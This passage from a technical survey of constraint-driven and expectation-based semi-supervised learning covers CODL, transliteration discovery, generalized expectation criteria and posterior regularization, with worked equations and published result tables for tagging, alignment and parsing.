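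The argument also gives CODL an objective, which is to make $\Omega$ as large as possible by choosing both the model's parameters and the labels of the unlabeled data. Step 2 improves the labels for fixed parameters, step 3 improves the parameters for fixed labels, and neither can lower $\Omega$. However, this guarantee requires an exact search and $K = 1$, and it does not cover the mixing step. $\Omega$ is also not a true likelihood, and it can have many local maxima. Chang therefore considers a good starting point essential and uses labeled examples to get one. (The thesis also places CODL with hard rules in the same family of EM algorithms as posterior regularization, which uses expectation constraints.)

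With penalties estimated in this way, soft rules beat hard rules on citations when there were 300 labeled examples (94.3% against 92.8%), but were slightly behind with five (77.7% against 78.2%). Five citations are probably too few to estimate how often each rule has exceptions.

### What the rules left undecided

CODL needed labeled citations because its rules alone are not enough to identify the correct fields. In the Andersen citation, a program could put everything before "May 1994" in the author field and the rest in the date field. This labeling starts with the author, changes field only at a comma, uses no field more than once and labels the year as a date. The remaining rules concern words or quotation marks that do not occur in the citation. The labeling therefore obeys all eleven rules, even though it marks no title or institution.

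The 2007 rules also treat the journal and book title fields symmetrically. One rule requires words such as "proceedings" and "journal" to belong to one of these two fields, and no other rule mentions either field, so swapping them throughout would leave every rule satisfied. The thesis breaks this symmetry by adding a rule that the word "journal" belongs to the journal field.

In the main experiments, labeled citations settled such questions, because the initial model was trained on them and the mixing step added part of that model to every later one. The results therefore show that rules can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but not that they can replace labels.

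### Matching names without labeled pairs

Chang, Goldwasser and colleagues (2009), in *Unsupervised Constraint Driven Learning For Transliteration Discovery*, did away with the labeled examples. Transliteration writes a name in another language while keeping its pronunciation, as when "Ivan" becomes "Иван" in Russian. Their program gets an English name and a list of candidate words in Russian, Hebrew or Chinese (written in Latin letters), and must pick the match.

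The program starts from a romanization table instead of labeled pairs. The table lists the most common counterpart of each character. Character pairs in the table have a weight of 0, and all other pairs have a weight of −1. To compare two words, the program looks for the character alignment with the highest total weight and divides that total by the length of the candidate.

All the constraints on the alignment are hard. Each character must match exactly one character or a blank, and matches must not cross, so the characters stay in order. Neither word may be more than about twice as long as the other. Each language also has 17 to 24 rules about which sounds can correspond.

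In each round, the program treats the highest-scoring candidate for each name as correct and the other candidates as wrong. It trains a linear classifier on the aligned character pairs to get new weights, then ranks the candidates again. The table shows the percentage of names for which the correct candidate came first, before training and after 20 rounds.

| Information used | Chinese, before → after | Russian, before → after | Hebrew, before → after |
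|---|---|---|---|
| Romanization table | 0.5 → 0.3 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 |
| Table and general constraints | 67.1 → 82.2 | 74.3 → 86.7 | 45.0 → 76.0 |
| Table and all constraints | 73.4 → 84.7 | 79.3 → 90.0 | 66.0 → 85.0 |

Without the constraints, the program used a looser method that paired characters in nearby positions. Nearly all its first choices were wrong, so it trained on wrong examples and did not improve. With the constraints, most first choices were right for Chinese and Russian, and almost half were right for Hebrew. That was enough for training to correct many of the remaining errors.

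The program also did well against systems that used labels. On a larger Russian test with 727 names and 50,648 candidate words, it found the right word for 73% of the names. An earlier system reached 63%, although it started from 20 labeled pairs and compared how often words appeared in the news over time. On Hebrew, the program was about as good as a supervised system with 250 labeled pairs. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct candidate, was 0.899, compared with 0.894 for the supervised system.

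This success depended on information that the citation rules did not provide. The romanization table shows roughly which characters correspond, so a systematically swapped alphabet would score badly from the start. The program also assumes that each name has a match among the candidates. People still supplied the table and the rules, but for a whole language instead of for individual names.

### Rules in neural and language models

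A language model can now split references into fields from a few examples in its prompt, but a specialized tool may still do better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (2026) compares language models with GROBID, a program for processing scholarly documents. GROBID did best on one collection, but the strongest language models did better on another with unusual layouts and references in several languages.

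*Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) trains a neural network to assign several labels to each input, using a scheme that closely resembles a single cycle of CODL with $K = 1$. The network first trains on labeled data. For each unlabeled input, beam search then finds a likely output that obeys the constraints, and the network trains again on these pseudo-labels together with the gold labels. CODL instead mixes the parameters learned from the labeled data with those learned from the pseudo-labels.

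Applying rules at test time has had a larger role in language models, particularly for generating programs, where a decoder can exclude any token that would break the syntax. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) proves that, for constrained conditional models, applying a constraint at test time can reduce error if and only if the model violates the constraint more often than the true data do. Penalizing violations during training therefore leaves less for the rules to correct at test time.

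In *Constraint-Aware Training*, Kim (2026) asks whether a model should learn such rules at all if the decoder will enforce them anyway. Ordinary training teaches a language model to avoid tokens that the decoder would reject. Kim proposes an objective that leaves this to the decoder. In a controlled experiment with synthetic data, this objective gave a lower prediction loss than ordinary training for the same model size and amount of data.

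This is consistent with the benefit of rules in CODL's training, because CODL used the rules to correct the training examples, while Kim's objective changes what a model has to learn from its examples.

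## Classifying text from labeled words: generalized expectation criteria

The rules in CODL apply to one citation at a time, whereas expectation constraints can express knowledge that holds only on average, for example that most messages with the word "puck" are about hockey. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007) proposed a way to train on such knowledge. A *generalized expectation criterion* is a term in the training objective that scores an average of the model's predictions. For example, a developer may expect at least 70% of the documents with the word "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball. McCallum and his coauthors argue that people have better intuitions about such averages than about a model's weights, which interact in complicated ways.

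### The penalty for one word

*Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) uses the idea to classify text without labeled documents. An annotator instead labels words, called *labeled features*, such as "puck" for hockey and "pitching" for baseball. The classifier is a log-linear model with a weight $\theta$ for every combination of word and class.

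Each labeled word $k$ gets a target distribution $\hat{p}_k$, which gives 0.9 to the class the annotator chose and divides the other 0.1 equally among the remaining classes. If $U_k$ is the set of unlabeled documents that contain the word, the model's average prediction for them is

$$\bar{p}_k(y) = \frac{1}{|U_k|} \sum_{x \in U_k} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training minimizes the divergence between target and average, added up over the labeled words, plus a term that keeps the weights small:

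$$\min_\theta \; \sum_k \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}_k \,\|\, \bar{p}_k) + \sum_j \frac{\theta_j^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the model's average prediction for the "puck" documents is 0.6 hockey and 0.4 baseball. The penalty is then

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

It falls to zero when the average reaches 0.9 and rises again beyond that, to about 0.144 at an average of 0.99.

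Labeling words for both classes avoids two of the problems with the spam pairs. The predicted probability of hockey should average 0.9 over documents containing "puck" and 0.1 over documents containing "pitching". A model that gives every document the same output can't meet both targets. The right model with its two classes swapped can't meet them either, so no labeled document is needed to show which class is hockey.

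### How the model learns about other words

The annotator has said nothing about "goal", but the model can learn that it is a hockey word because it often occurs in the same documents as "puck". With two classes, let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability of hockey for document $x$, $q$ the average of $p(x)$ over the "puck" documents, and $x_j$ the number of times word $j$ occurs. The slope of the penalty with respect to the word's hockey weight is

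$$-\left(\frac{0.9}{q} - \frac{0.1}{1-q}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{|U_k|} \sum_{x \in U_k} p(x)\,(1 - p(x))\, x_j$$

At $q = 0.6$ the first factor is 1.25. If the prediction is 0.6 for every "puck" document and each contains "puck" once, the slope for "puck" is $-1.25 \times 0.24 = -0.30$. If half of these documents also contain "goal" once, the slope for "goal" is $-0.15$, so a small gradient step raises the weight of "goal" half as much as that of "puck". The classifier can then recognize hockey messages that mention goals but not pucks.

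Common words such as "the" occur with both "puck" and "pitching", so the two penalties push these words' weights in opposite directions.

The term that favors small weights also helps spread weight across words. In a document with both "puck" and "goal", weights of 1 and 1 contribute as much to the hockey score as weights of 2 and 0, but their squares add up to 2 instead of 4.

Druck and colleagues tested how much the unlabeled words contribute. Candidate words came from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and a simulated annotator used gold labels to select and label the informative ones. The table gives macro-averaged F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and counts all classes equally. The last column shows about how many labeled documents another method, which also used unlabeled documents, needed to do as well.

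| Task | Labeled words vote | Weights for labeled words only | Weights for all words | Equivalent labeled documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.779 | 0.853 | 0.915 | 40 |
| IBM or Mac | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.817 | 50 |
| Medicine or space | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.927 | 40 |
| 20 newsgroups | 0.493 | 0.585 | 0.667 | 300 |
| Real or model cars and aircraft | 0.577 | 0.520 | 0.559 | 80 |
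| Positive or negative film review | 0.616 | 0.607 | 0.623 | 20 |

Unlabeled words helped considerably when the classes were ordinary topics but made little difference for film reviews, where the simulated annotator accepted fewer than five of the 50 candidates on average. When the researchers used gold labels to choose the candidates as well, the score for film reviews rose from 0.623 to 0.797. The method therefore depends on finding good words, which is harder for sentiment than for sports.

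### Different models with the same average

A text classifier has thousands of weights but perhaps only a few dozen labeled words to constrain them, so many different settings can satisfy all the constraints. McCallum and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other terms in the objective to choose one.

Suppose 100 documents contain "puck", of which 90 are about hockey and 10 are about baseball. A model that predicts hockey with probability 0.9 for all 100 has a penalty of zero. The penalty is also zero for a model that is certain of hockey for any 90 of them and certain of baseball for the other 10, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose those 10. Such a model makes no errors if it chooses the 10 baseball documents, but 20 errors if it chooses 10 hockey documents instead.

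The uniform prediction of 0.9 is acceptable here, because labeling every "puck" document as hockey is right 90% of the time. A uniform prediction is much worse when the constraint applies to the whole dataset.

### Matching class proportions

Mann and McCallum (2007), in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, had already combined a similar penalty with a small number of labeled examples. Their method, *expectation regularization*, penalizes the divergence between an expected label distribution and the model's average prediction. In their experiments, the expected distribution was the proportion of each class in the whole dataset rather than in separate groups, a special case they call label regularization.

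This constraint has a trivial solution. If the classes make up 50%, 35% and 15% of the data, a model can predict these probabilities for every example. The average prediction then matches the constraint, but the largest class is always the most probable, so the classifier assigns every example to it. Mann and McCallum report that training occasionally ended this way.

Counting only the winning class for each example would exclude this solution, but the count does not change smoothly with the weights, so gradient methods can't use it. They instead sharpened the predictions with a temperature $T$ below 1:

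$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \phi(x, y)}{T}\right)$$

*Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) uses $T = 0.1$ for problems with more than two classes and $T = 1$, which has no effect, for two classes. The 2007 preprint gives $T = 10$ for more than two classes, but by its formula that would flatten the predictions. At $T = 0.1$, predictions of 50%, 35% and 15% become roughly 97%, 3% and 0%, which no longer match the class proportions.

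The trivial solution still exists, because dividing all the weights by ten cancels the sharpening. The temperature only makes confident predictions easier to reach, because they need smaller weights. The labeled examples also discourage the trivial solution, since identical predictions for every example fit them poorly.

Another option is *entropy regularization*, which rewards confident predictions on unlabeled data. On its own it has the opposite problem, because a model can be fully confident by giving every example the same label. Constraining the class proportions rules out that solution, so the two terms should complement each other, but the combination improved on label regularization for only two of the five datasets. Even together, the terms do not determine which examples belong to which class.

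Class proportions helped less as the number of labeled examples grew. In predicting protein structure, they raised accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1% with two labeled examples and from 56.7% to 58.5% with 100, but with 1,000, accuracy was 65.4% with or without them.

### When the targets are wrong

In the main experiments, Mann and McCallum calculated the class proportions from the gold labels of all the data. A developer would usually have to estimate them, so they also tested inaccurate proportions. In one dataset for recognizing names in text, 84% of the examples belonged to the largest class. Training with this proportion set to 80% caused almost no loss of accuracy, and setting it to 61% reduced accuracy only slightly. They produced these errors by moving all the proportions toward equality, which keeps the classes in the same order by size, so the test provides little evidence about what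 happens if a developer gets that order wrong.

Estimating the proportions from the few labels already used in training worked less well. With ten labeled citations, a model that extracts citation fields was 56.1% accurate without the proportions, 57.9% with accurate proportions and 55.5% with estimated ones.

The targets for labeled words are also rough. Druck and colleagues used 0.9 for every word and concluded from their results that precise targets are unnecessary. That seems right for separating broad topics, but better targets helped in some later work on sequences.

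### Labeling words against the clock

Druck and colleagues also timed three annotators on three tasks: IBM or Mac, medicine or space, and baseball or hockey. For each task, an annotator went through up to 100 words suggested by the topic model and then 100 documents, and could skip any that seemed unclear. Labeling the words first gave the annotators practice before they reached the documents. The program also chose the documents with the least certain predictions, to make each document label more useful.

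On the IBM-or-Mac task, one minute of labeling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labeling documents gave 77%. On the baseball-or-hockey task, one annotator's classifier reached 90% after 90 seconds of labeling words, compared with about 50% after the same time labeling documents. The main advantage of labeling words was speed. Across all the experiments, it was 3.7 times faster on average than labeling documents, and final accuracy was one percentage point higher.

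The annotators were less selective than the simulated annotator. They labeled 96% of the words it would have accepted, but they also labeled words it would have rejected, which made up 38% of their total. Most of these extra words were moderately relevant, and the classifiers still usually did well.

Three annotators are too few for a reliable estimate of the time saved, and all three tasks have obvious keywords, such as "nasa" and "doctor". The classifier trained on labeled documents used entropy regularization, and its accuracy sometimes jumped sharply within 30 seconds of labeling. A more stable method might have narrowed the gap.

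### Sequence models and the choice of words

*Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (Mann and McCallum, 2008) extended the method to the apartment advertisements that Chang and colleagues had used. A conditional random field is a log-linear model of a whole sequence of labels, with features for neighboring labels. The constraints were 33 prototypes that Haghighi and Klein had selected using labeled data, such as "kitchen" for the label "features" and "electricity" for the label "utilities".

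With these words and no labeled advertisements, the model labeled 68.3% of the words and symbols correctly, compared with 71.5% for Haghighi and Klein's model. Both models used extra features that marked words similar to the 33. Without those features, the model labeled 66.9% correctly and Haghighi and Klein's labeled 53.7%.

Those scores came from setting a target of 0.99 for each word's most common field. When Mann and McCallum estimated the targets from labeled occurrences of the words instead, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 73.0%. Labeling 257 occurrences was enough to reach 71%, while labeling whole advertisements took more than 2,000 labeled words and symbols to reach the same accuracy. With 1,000 labeled occurrences, accuracy was higher when they were spread over 99 words (almost 76%) than over 33 (72%), even though the targets for individual words were less precise.

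With 100 labeled advertisements, the model scored 80.1%, compared with 78.6% for CODL without its rules at test time and 81.7% with them. The comparison is inexact because the two methods used different constraints and labeled examples. Training was slow because the gradient requires the covariance between the constrained quantities and the model's features. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) describes the objective as computationally intensive to optimize for this reason.

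In *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009) let the program choose which words to have labeled. Their best method overall favored words that occur where the model's predictions are uncertain. It scored each word by multiplying the average entropy of the predictions at its occurrences by the logarithm of its frequency, so that very rare words did not dominate. After each round of labeling, the program retrained the model and chose more words.

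The first experiment simulated ten minutes of annotation, assuming 4 seconds to label a word, 2 to skip one and 0.7 to label a single word or symbol in a text. On the apartment advertisements, the final accuracy was 74.6% with the chosen words, 71.6% with the most frequent words and 64.8% with random ones. Labeling whole advertisements gave at most 57.9%. On citations, the chosen words gave 88.1% and random words 83.7%. In a small trial with three real annotators, all three got better results from labeling words than from labeling text.

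### Keywords in the age of language models

Druck's classifier starts with no information about what English words mean, so a person has to label "puck" as a hockey word. A large language model has learned this connection from its training text, so a developer can describe the classes in a prompt instead. For an ordinary topic classifier, this removes most of the need to label words.

Running a large model on every document can still be expensive, so developers often use one to train or guide a smaller model. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) prompts a language model to produce pseudo-labels for unlabeled text. *Text2Graph* (2025) has a language model label only some documents, and a graph neural network then spreads the labels to related ones.

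Keywords remain useful as an intermediate step. In *TEAMMix* (2026), which sorts texts into a hierarchy of classes, a language model writes the keywords for each class in place of an annotator, emphasizing words that separate similar classes. The method combines these keywords with terms from the texts and uses both to assign initial classes.

Labels from people can still be better than labels from a language model. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) trained four small classifiers on either 1,497 tweets labeled by people or the same number labeled by a language model. The human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher. Training on all 11,451 tweets the language model labeled reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The language-model calls cost less than $0.70 in total, including a comparison of three candidate models on a separate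 evaluation set of 1,000 tweets.

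## Constraining what a model believes on average: posterior regularization

Expectation constraints can also guide models with latent variables, such as the taggers and grammars that fitted their text increasingly well while getting the structure wrong. Ganchev and colleagues proposed *posterior regularization*, a small change to EM that restricts the model's posterior during training but leaves the model itself unchanged. Several early applications targeted a known error of EM, so we can check whether the constraint corrected it.

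### The set of permitted distributions

A developer first chooses features $\phi(X, Y)$, which are numbers computed from the unlabeled text $X$ and a labeling $Y$ of it, and bounds $b$ on their averages. The permitted distributions over labelings form the set

$$Q = \{\, q(Y) : \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(X, Y)] \le b \,\}$$

The earlier rule required a tagger to find at least one verb per sentence on average. Here, each sentence has one feature, the negative of its verb count, and the bound is −1. Keeping the feature's average at or below −1 keeps the average verb count at or above 1.

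Training maximizes the log-likelihood $L(\theta)$ minus the KL divergence between the model's posterior and the nearest permitted distribution:

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Y) \,\|\, p_\theta(Y \mid X)\big)$$

If $Q$ contains every distribution, the penalty is zero and training reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. If $Q$ contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on one labeling $Y^*$, the penalty is $-\log p_\theta(Y^* \mid X)$. The objective then becomes $\log p_\theta(X, Y^*)$, which is supervised training on $Y^*$. Most constraints fall between these extremes.

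The trained model can still violate the constraints, because a higher likelihood may outweigh the penalty. The developer can also make the constraints soft, which is useful when there are many of them and no distribution satisfies them all.

### The changed E-step

Ordinary EM alternately increases a function of the parameters and a distribution $q$ over labelings:

$$F(q, \theta) = L(\theta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Y) \,\|\, p_\theta(Y \mid X)\big)$$

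For fixed parameters, the E-step finds the best $q$, which is the posterior. The M-step finds the best parameters for fixed $q$. Posterior regularization changes only the E-step, by restricting $q$ to $Q$.

To find this $q$, give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$, and add a multiplier $\gamma$ to make the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize is

$$\sum_Y q(Y) \log \frac{q(Y)}{p_\theta(Y \mid X)} + \lambda \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}_q[\phi(X, Y)] - b\big) + \gamma \Big(\sum_Y q(Y) - 1\Big)$$

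Setting the derivative with respect to $q(Y)$ to zero gives $\log q(Y) + 1 - \log p_\theta(Y \mid X) + \lambda \cdot \phi(X, Y) + \gamma = 0$, and therefore

$$q(Y) = \frac{p_\theta(Y \mid X)\, \exp(-\lambda \cdot \phi(X, Y))}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ is the sum of the numerator over all labelings. The right multipliers are those that maximize $-b \cdot \lambda - \log Z(\lambda)$. This search involves one number per constraint instead of one per labeling, which matters because a ten-word sentence with 12 possible tags per word has about 62 billion labelings. If the posterior already satisfies every constraint, all the multipliers are zero and the E-step is the ordinary one.

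Computing $Z(\lambda)$ is fast enough if the features are sums over small parts of the labeling, but could be too slow otherwise. The number of verbs, for instance, is a sum over words. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the constraint only multiplies the probability of each verb tag by $e^{\lambda}$. The result has the same form as the posterior of a hidden Markov model, so the usual algorithm for those models still works. If the rule had to hold in every labeling, the constraint could not be split up by word, because whether a word must be a verb would depend on the tags of all the other words.

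The objective $J$ never falls from one round to the next. Let $q_{t+1}$ be the best permitted distribution for the parameters $\theta_t$, so that $J(\theta_t) = F(q_{t+1}, \theta_t)$. The M-step can't lower $F$, and neither can the next E-step, because $q_{t+1}$ is still one of its options:

$$J(\theta_{t+1}) = F(q_{t+2}, \theta_{t+1}) \ge F(q_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \ge F(q_{t+1}, \theta_t) = J(\theta_t)$$

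As with ordinary EM, training can still stop at a local maximum.

### At least one verb, on average

Suppose a model reads the sentence "Dogs bark" and gives "dogs" a probability of 0.2 of being a verb and "bark" a probability of 0.3, independently of each other. The expected number of verbs is 0.5, so the posterior violates the verb rule.

The E-step multiplies the odds of both words by the same factor $k = e^{\lambda}$. The odds are 0.25 for "dogs" and about 0.429 for "bark". Two probabilities add up to 1 when the product of their odds is 1, so

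$$0.25k \times 0.429k = 1, \qquad k \approx 3.06$$

The new probabilities are 0.433 for "dogs" and 0.567 for "bark". In the M-step, "bark" counts as 0.567 of a verb instead of 0.3.

The rule holds only on average. The probability that the sentence has no verb falls from 0.56 to about 0.25, and the probability that both words are verbs is also about 0.25. Excluding the analysis without a verb would instead give "dogs" a 0.45 probability of being a verb and "bark" a 0.68 probability. The words would no longer be independent, because if "dogs" were not a verb, "bark" would have to be one.

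The rule also doesn't determine which word is the verb. If the model had started with 0.3 for "dogs" and 0.2 for "bark", the E-step would have favored "dogs". Ganchev and colleagues use a second rule that each sentence has at least one noun on average, but swapping the noun and verb tags throughout a corpus leaves both rules satisfied. The rules are necessary but not sufficient for correct tagging, so telling nouns from verbs also depends on the likelihood, the starting point or some labels.

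Posterior regularization also works for log-linear models, where unlabeled text affects the training objective only through the penalty. Without labels or a preference for small weights, every model whose posterior lies in $Q$ has the same objective value.

For such models, the M-step trains the model to predict $q$, so $q$ serves as a set of soft pseudo-labels. A neural network can also learn from these, but the E-step is exact only when the network's output distribution factors over small groups of labels. A language model makes each token depend on all the earlier ones, so a developer generally has to use samples to estimate even a simple average, such as how many times a word occurs.

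### Rare words that attract too many links

Word alignment is the task of matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints* (Graça, Ganchev and Taskar, 2010) uses a hidden Markov model that generates the words of one language from those of the other. The hidden state for each generated word is the position of the source word it translates, or a null state if it translates none.

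EM tends to link rare source words to too many words, often four or five. A common word occurs in many sentences, so EM has to divide its translation probability among many possible translations. A rare word occurs in only a few, so EM can give a high translation probability to every unexplained word in them. This raises the likelihood of those sentences and barely affects the others.

The first constraint limits each source word to one link on average. In the six language pairs studied, between 86% and 98% of links in hand-aligned text are one-to-one. Building a strict one-to-one rule into the model would require summing over all one-to-one matchings, and no efficient algorithm for this is known. But the expected number of links is a sum over words, so the constrained E-step remains practical.

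The second constraint requires each possible link to have the same probability in a model that generates French from English and in one that generates English from French. The two models make different mistakes, so the researchers trained them together. The constraint implies the one-to-one limit, because each model already allows every generated word at most one source word.

The table shows how the constraints changed the alignments. Symmetry is the share of links found in at least one direction that were found in both.

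| Measure | EM | With the constraint | Hand-aligned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one links, English–French | 78% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| One-to-one links, English–Portuguese | 84.7% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| Symmetry, English–French | 48% | 89.9% | – |
| Symmetry, English–Portuguese | 48% | 94.2% | – |

At equal recall, the one-to-one constraint also raised alignment precision by a relative 11% on average, and the symmetry constraint raised it by 14%. A more complex model that represents how many words each source word generates raised it by 10%. Precision improved most for rare words, by up to 50 percentage points in English–French, although their recall fell slightly.

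The constraints also created new errors where the true alignment is not one-to-one, as the overshoot for Portuguese suggests. In one sentence pair, EM linked the English "met" to the French "séance est ouverte". Either constraint correctly linked "séance" to "house" instead, but also removed the correct link between "met" and "est ouverte".

People's alignments still influenced the result, because the researchers used a hand-aligned development set to decide when to stop training. The constraints made training slower. For the symmetry constraint, solving the E-step precisely raised training time on 10,000 sentences from 14 minutes to more than four hours, but improved the area under the precision-recall curve from 70% to 85%.

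As with CODL's rules, a developer can apply the constraints again at test time by predicting with $q$ instead of the model's own posterior. In word alignment, this improved results slightly further. The one-to-one constraint was more useful in training, and symmetry was more useful at test time.

### Two classifiers that should agree

Agreement can also link two classifiers that see different parts of the input. Ganchev and colleagues tested this on classifying names in news text, where one classifier saw the name itself and the other saw the words around it. When the E-step requires the two to give the same probabilities, the solution is

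$$q(y) \propto \sqrt{p_1(y)\, p_2(y)}$$

For example, if one classifier is 90% sure that "Jordan" is a person and the other is undecided, their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean is 3 to 1, so $q$ gives a 75% probability that "Jordan" is a person.

With 500 labeled names, accuracy rose from 74.0% for a single classifier to 76.4% for the pair, and with 2,000 it rose from 83.4% to 84.8%. Combining two classifiers trained only on the labeled data gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from training them to agree on unlabeled names.

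Two classifiers that always give the same constant answer also agree perfectly, but here the labeled names ruled out that solution. Agreement was less useful with more labels. In a test on finding noun phrases, agreement raised the F1 score from 73.2 to 78.2 with ten labeled sentences but lowered it from 91.3 to 90.6 with 500.

### Few tags for each word

When EM learns parts of speech without a dictionary, it tends to let most words take most tags, even though a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb but never a determiner. Earlier researchers had tried to correct this with priors that favor sparse parameters. According to Ganchev and colleagues, these priors encourage each tag to have few words, when the aim is for each word to have few tags.

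Their penalty takes the highest probability that each tag $t$ reaches at any occurrence $i$ of a word $w$, and adds these maxima up:

$$\sigma \sum_{w, t} \max_i \; q(\text{occurrence } i \text{ of } w \text{ has tag } t)$$

The developer sets the penalty's strength, $\sigma$. A tag adds to the penalty the first time a word takes it, and further occurrences with the same tag add nothing. Suppose a word occurs three times and its probability of being a noun is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with the rest on verb. The maxima are 0.9 for noun and 0.8 for verb, a total of 1.7. If the third noun probability rises to 0.9, the total falls to 1.

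The minimum total is 1, but reaching it doesn't guarantee that a word has few tags. The total is also 1 if every occurrence of the word has the same uniform distribution over all the tags. The penalty therefore has a trivial solution in which the model ignores context, and the likelihood has to rule it out.

Ganchev and colleagues tested the penalty on English, Portuguese and Bulgarian. For a model trained on gold tags, the average total per word was 1.23, 1.14 and 1.04, respectively. EM gave much higher totals, while the penalty and a sparse prior both brought the totals close to those of the gold-trained model. In all three languages, the tags produced with the penalty shared more information with the gold tags than those produced with EM or the prior.

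The prior often gave the lowest totals, but its tags were often less informative than EM's. Low totals are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good tagger.

The penalty corrected the spread of tags for each word, but it still tended to make the familiar error of dividing the nouns among four hidden states. This error does not hurt many-to-one scores, on which the penalty clearly beat both other methods, but the penalty did not always beat the prior on one-to-one scores. The researchers chose the penalty's strength by its performance on the gold tags.

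### Few kinds of dependency

*Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011) applied the same idea to grammars. A determiner can depend on a noun, but almost nothing depends on a determiner. Without such restrictions, even a four-word sequence of determiner, adjective, noun and verb has 30 possible trees.

They penalized the number of different pairs of parent and child tags in a corpus. The penalty for each pair is the highest probability that the pair has at any occurrence of the child tag. A pair with strong support in many places loses little probability, because the penalty's effect is divided among all those occurrences. A pair with support in only a few places loses much more and may disappear after several rounds.

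The experiments used the dependency model with valence on sentences of up to ten words in 12 languages, with gold part-of-speech tags as input. The table gives the percentage of words assigned the correct parent. The symmetric penalty treats each possible parent word separately, while the asymmetric one first adds up the probabilities of all possible parents with the same tag.

| Language | EM | Sparse prior | Symmetric penalty | Asymmetric penalty |
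|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 37.8 | 39.3 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Czech | 29.6 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Danish | 47.2 | 43.1 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Dutch | 37.1 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 37.5 |
| English | 45.8 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| German | 35.7 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 39.9 |
| Japanese | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| Portuguese | 35.7 | 38.7 | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| Slovene | 42.3 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 40.3 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 60.2 |
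| Swedish | 39.4 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 39.4 |
| Turkish | 46.8 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| Average | 40.9 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 47.4 |

The gains were large in some languages, but in Danish both penalties did worse than EM. The sparse prior helped less on average. It pushes every parent tag to have few kinds of children, although verbs need many.

In English and Spanish, among other languages, the penalty corrected EM's tendency to make nouns depend on determiners. Nouns sometimes occur without a determiner, but determiners rarely occur without a noun. If nouns depend on determiners, the nouns that have no determiner need another kind of parent, and this extra parent-child pair increases the penalty. Making determiners depend on nouns avoids the extra pair. With an extended version of the model, EM attached 129 nouns in the English test set to a determiner when their parent should have been a verb, and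 the penalty corrected these errors.

However, Klein and Manning had found that the direction of the link between noun and determiner is partly a matter of convention. For English, the symmetric penalty raised accuracy by 16.2 points, but by only 6.4 points (from 63.4% to 69.8%) when the direction of the links was ignored. Much of the gain therefore came from matching the annotators' directions rather than from finding new links. Even with the penalty, the model often made a modal such as "can" depend on the main verb, which is the convention in some of the other languages but the reverse of what the English annotators do.

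The penalty also gave the model no way to choose between possible parents with the same tag, such as two nouns that an adjective could belong to.

Gillenwater and colleagues chose the penalty strength by accuracy on the English test set and used it for the other languages. The exact choice was not critical in English, where 59 of the 60 settings they tried beat the best result with the sparse prior. But they found no reliable way to choose a strength without gold trees. Most of the learned grammars also used fewer kinds of dependency than the gold trees, so the best strength was not the one that reproduced the number in the gold trees.

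### Grammar from translations and universal rules

A constraint can also name particular dependencies. Ganchev and colleagues took sentences with English translations, parsed the English with a program trained on gold trees, and transferred its dependencies to Bulgarian and Spanish through the word alignments. Many of the transferred dependencies were wrong, so they required only that the Bulgarian or Spanish parser include, on average, 90% of those in each sentence. They chose this figure using unlabeled text.

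Without this information, the dependency model with valence reached at most 55.4% accuracy in Bulgarian and 41.7% in Spanish, and small changes in the starting point changed the results drastically. With it, accuracy was 67.8% and 69.5%, and training was stable even when all the parameters started equal. The transferred links thus determined much of the structure that likelihood had left open. Completing the transferred trees at random and training on the result was almost as accurate (66.5% and 68.2%), so most of the improvement came from the links themselves.

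*Using Universal Linguistic Knowledge to Guide Grammar Induction* (Naseem, Chen and colleagues, 2010) replaced the translations with one set of hand-written rules for all languages. Each rule names a dependency between two parts of speech that is common across languages. Expectation constraints require a minimum proportion of the dependencies to follow the rules.

For example, a rule that determiners depend on nouns would directly specify the direction that the sparsity penalty recovered indirectly. It would correct EM's error if the minimum proportion were high enough. Because the proportion is only a minimum, some constructions could still break the rule. But like the sparsity penalty, a rule about parts of speech can't distinguish between two nouns in the same sentence.

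### Four objectives for the same knowledge

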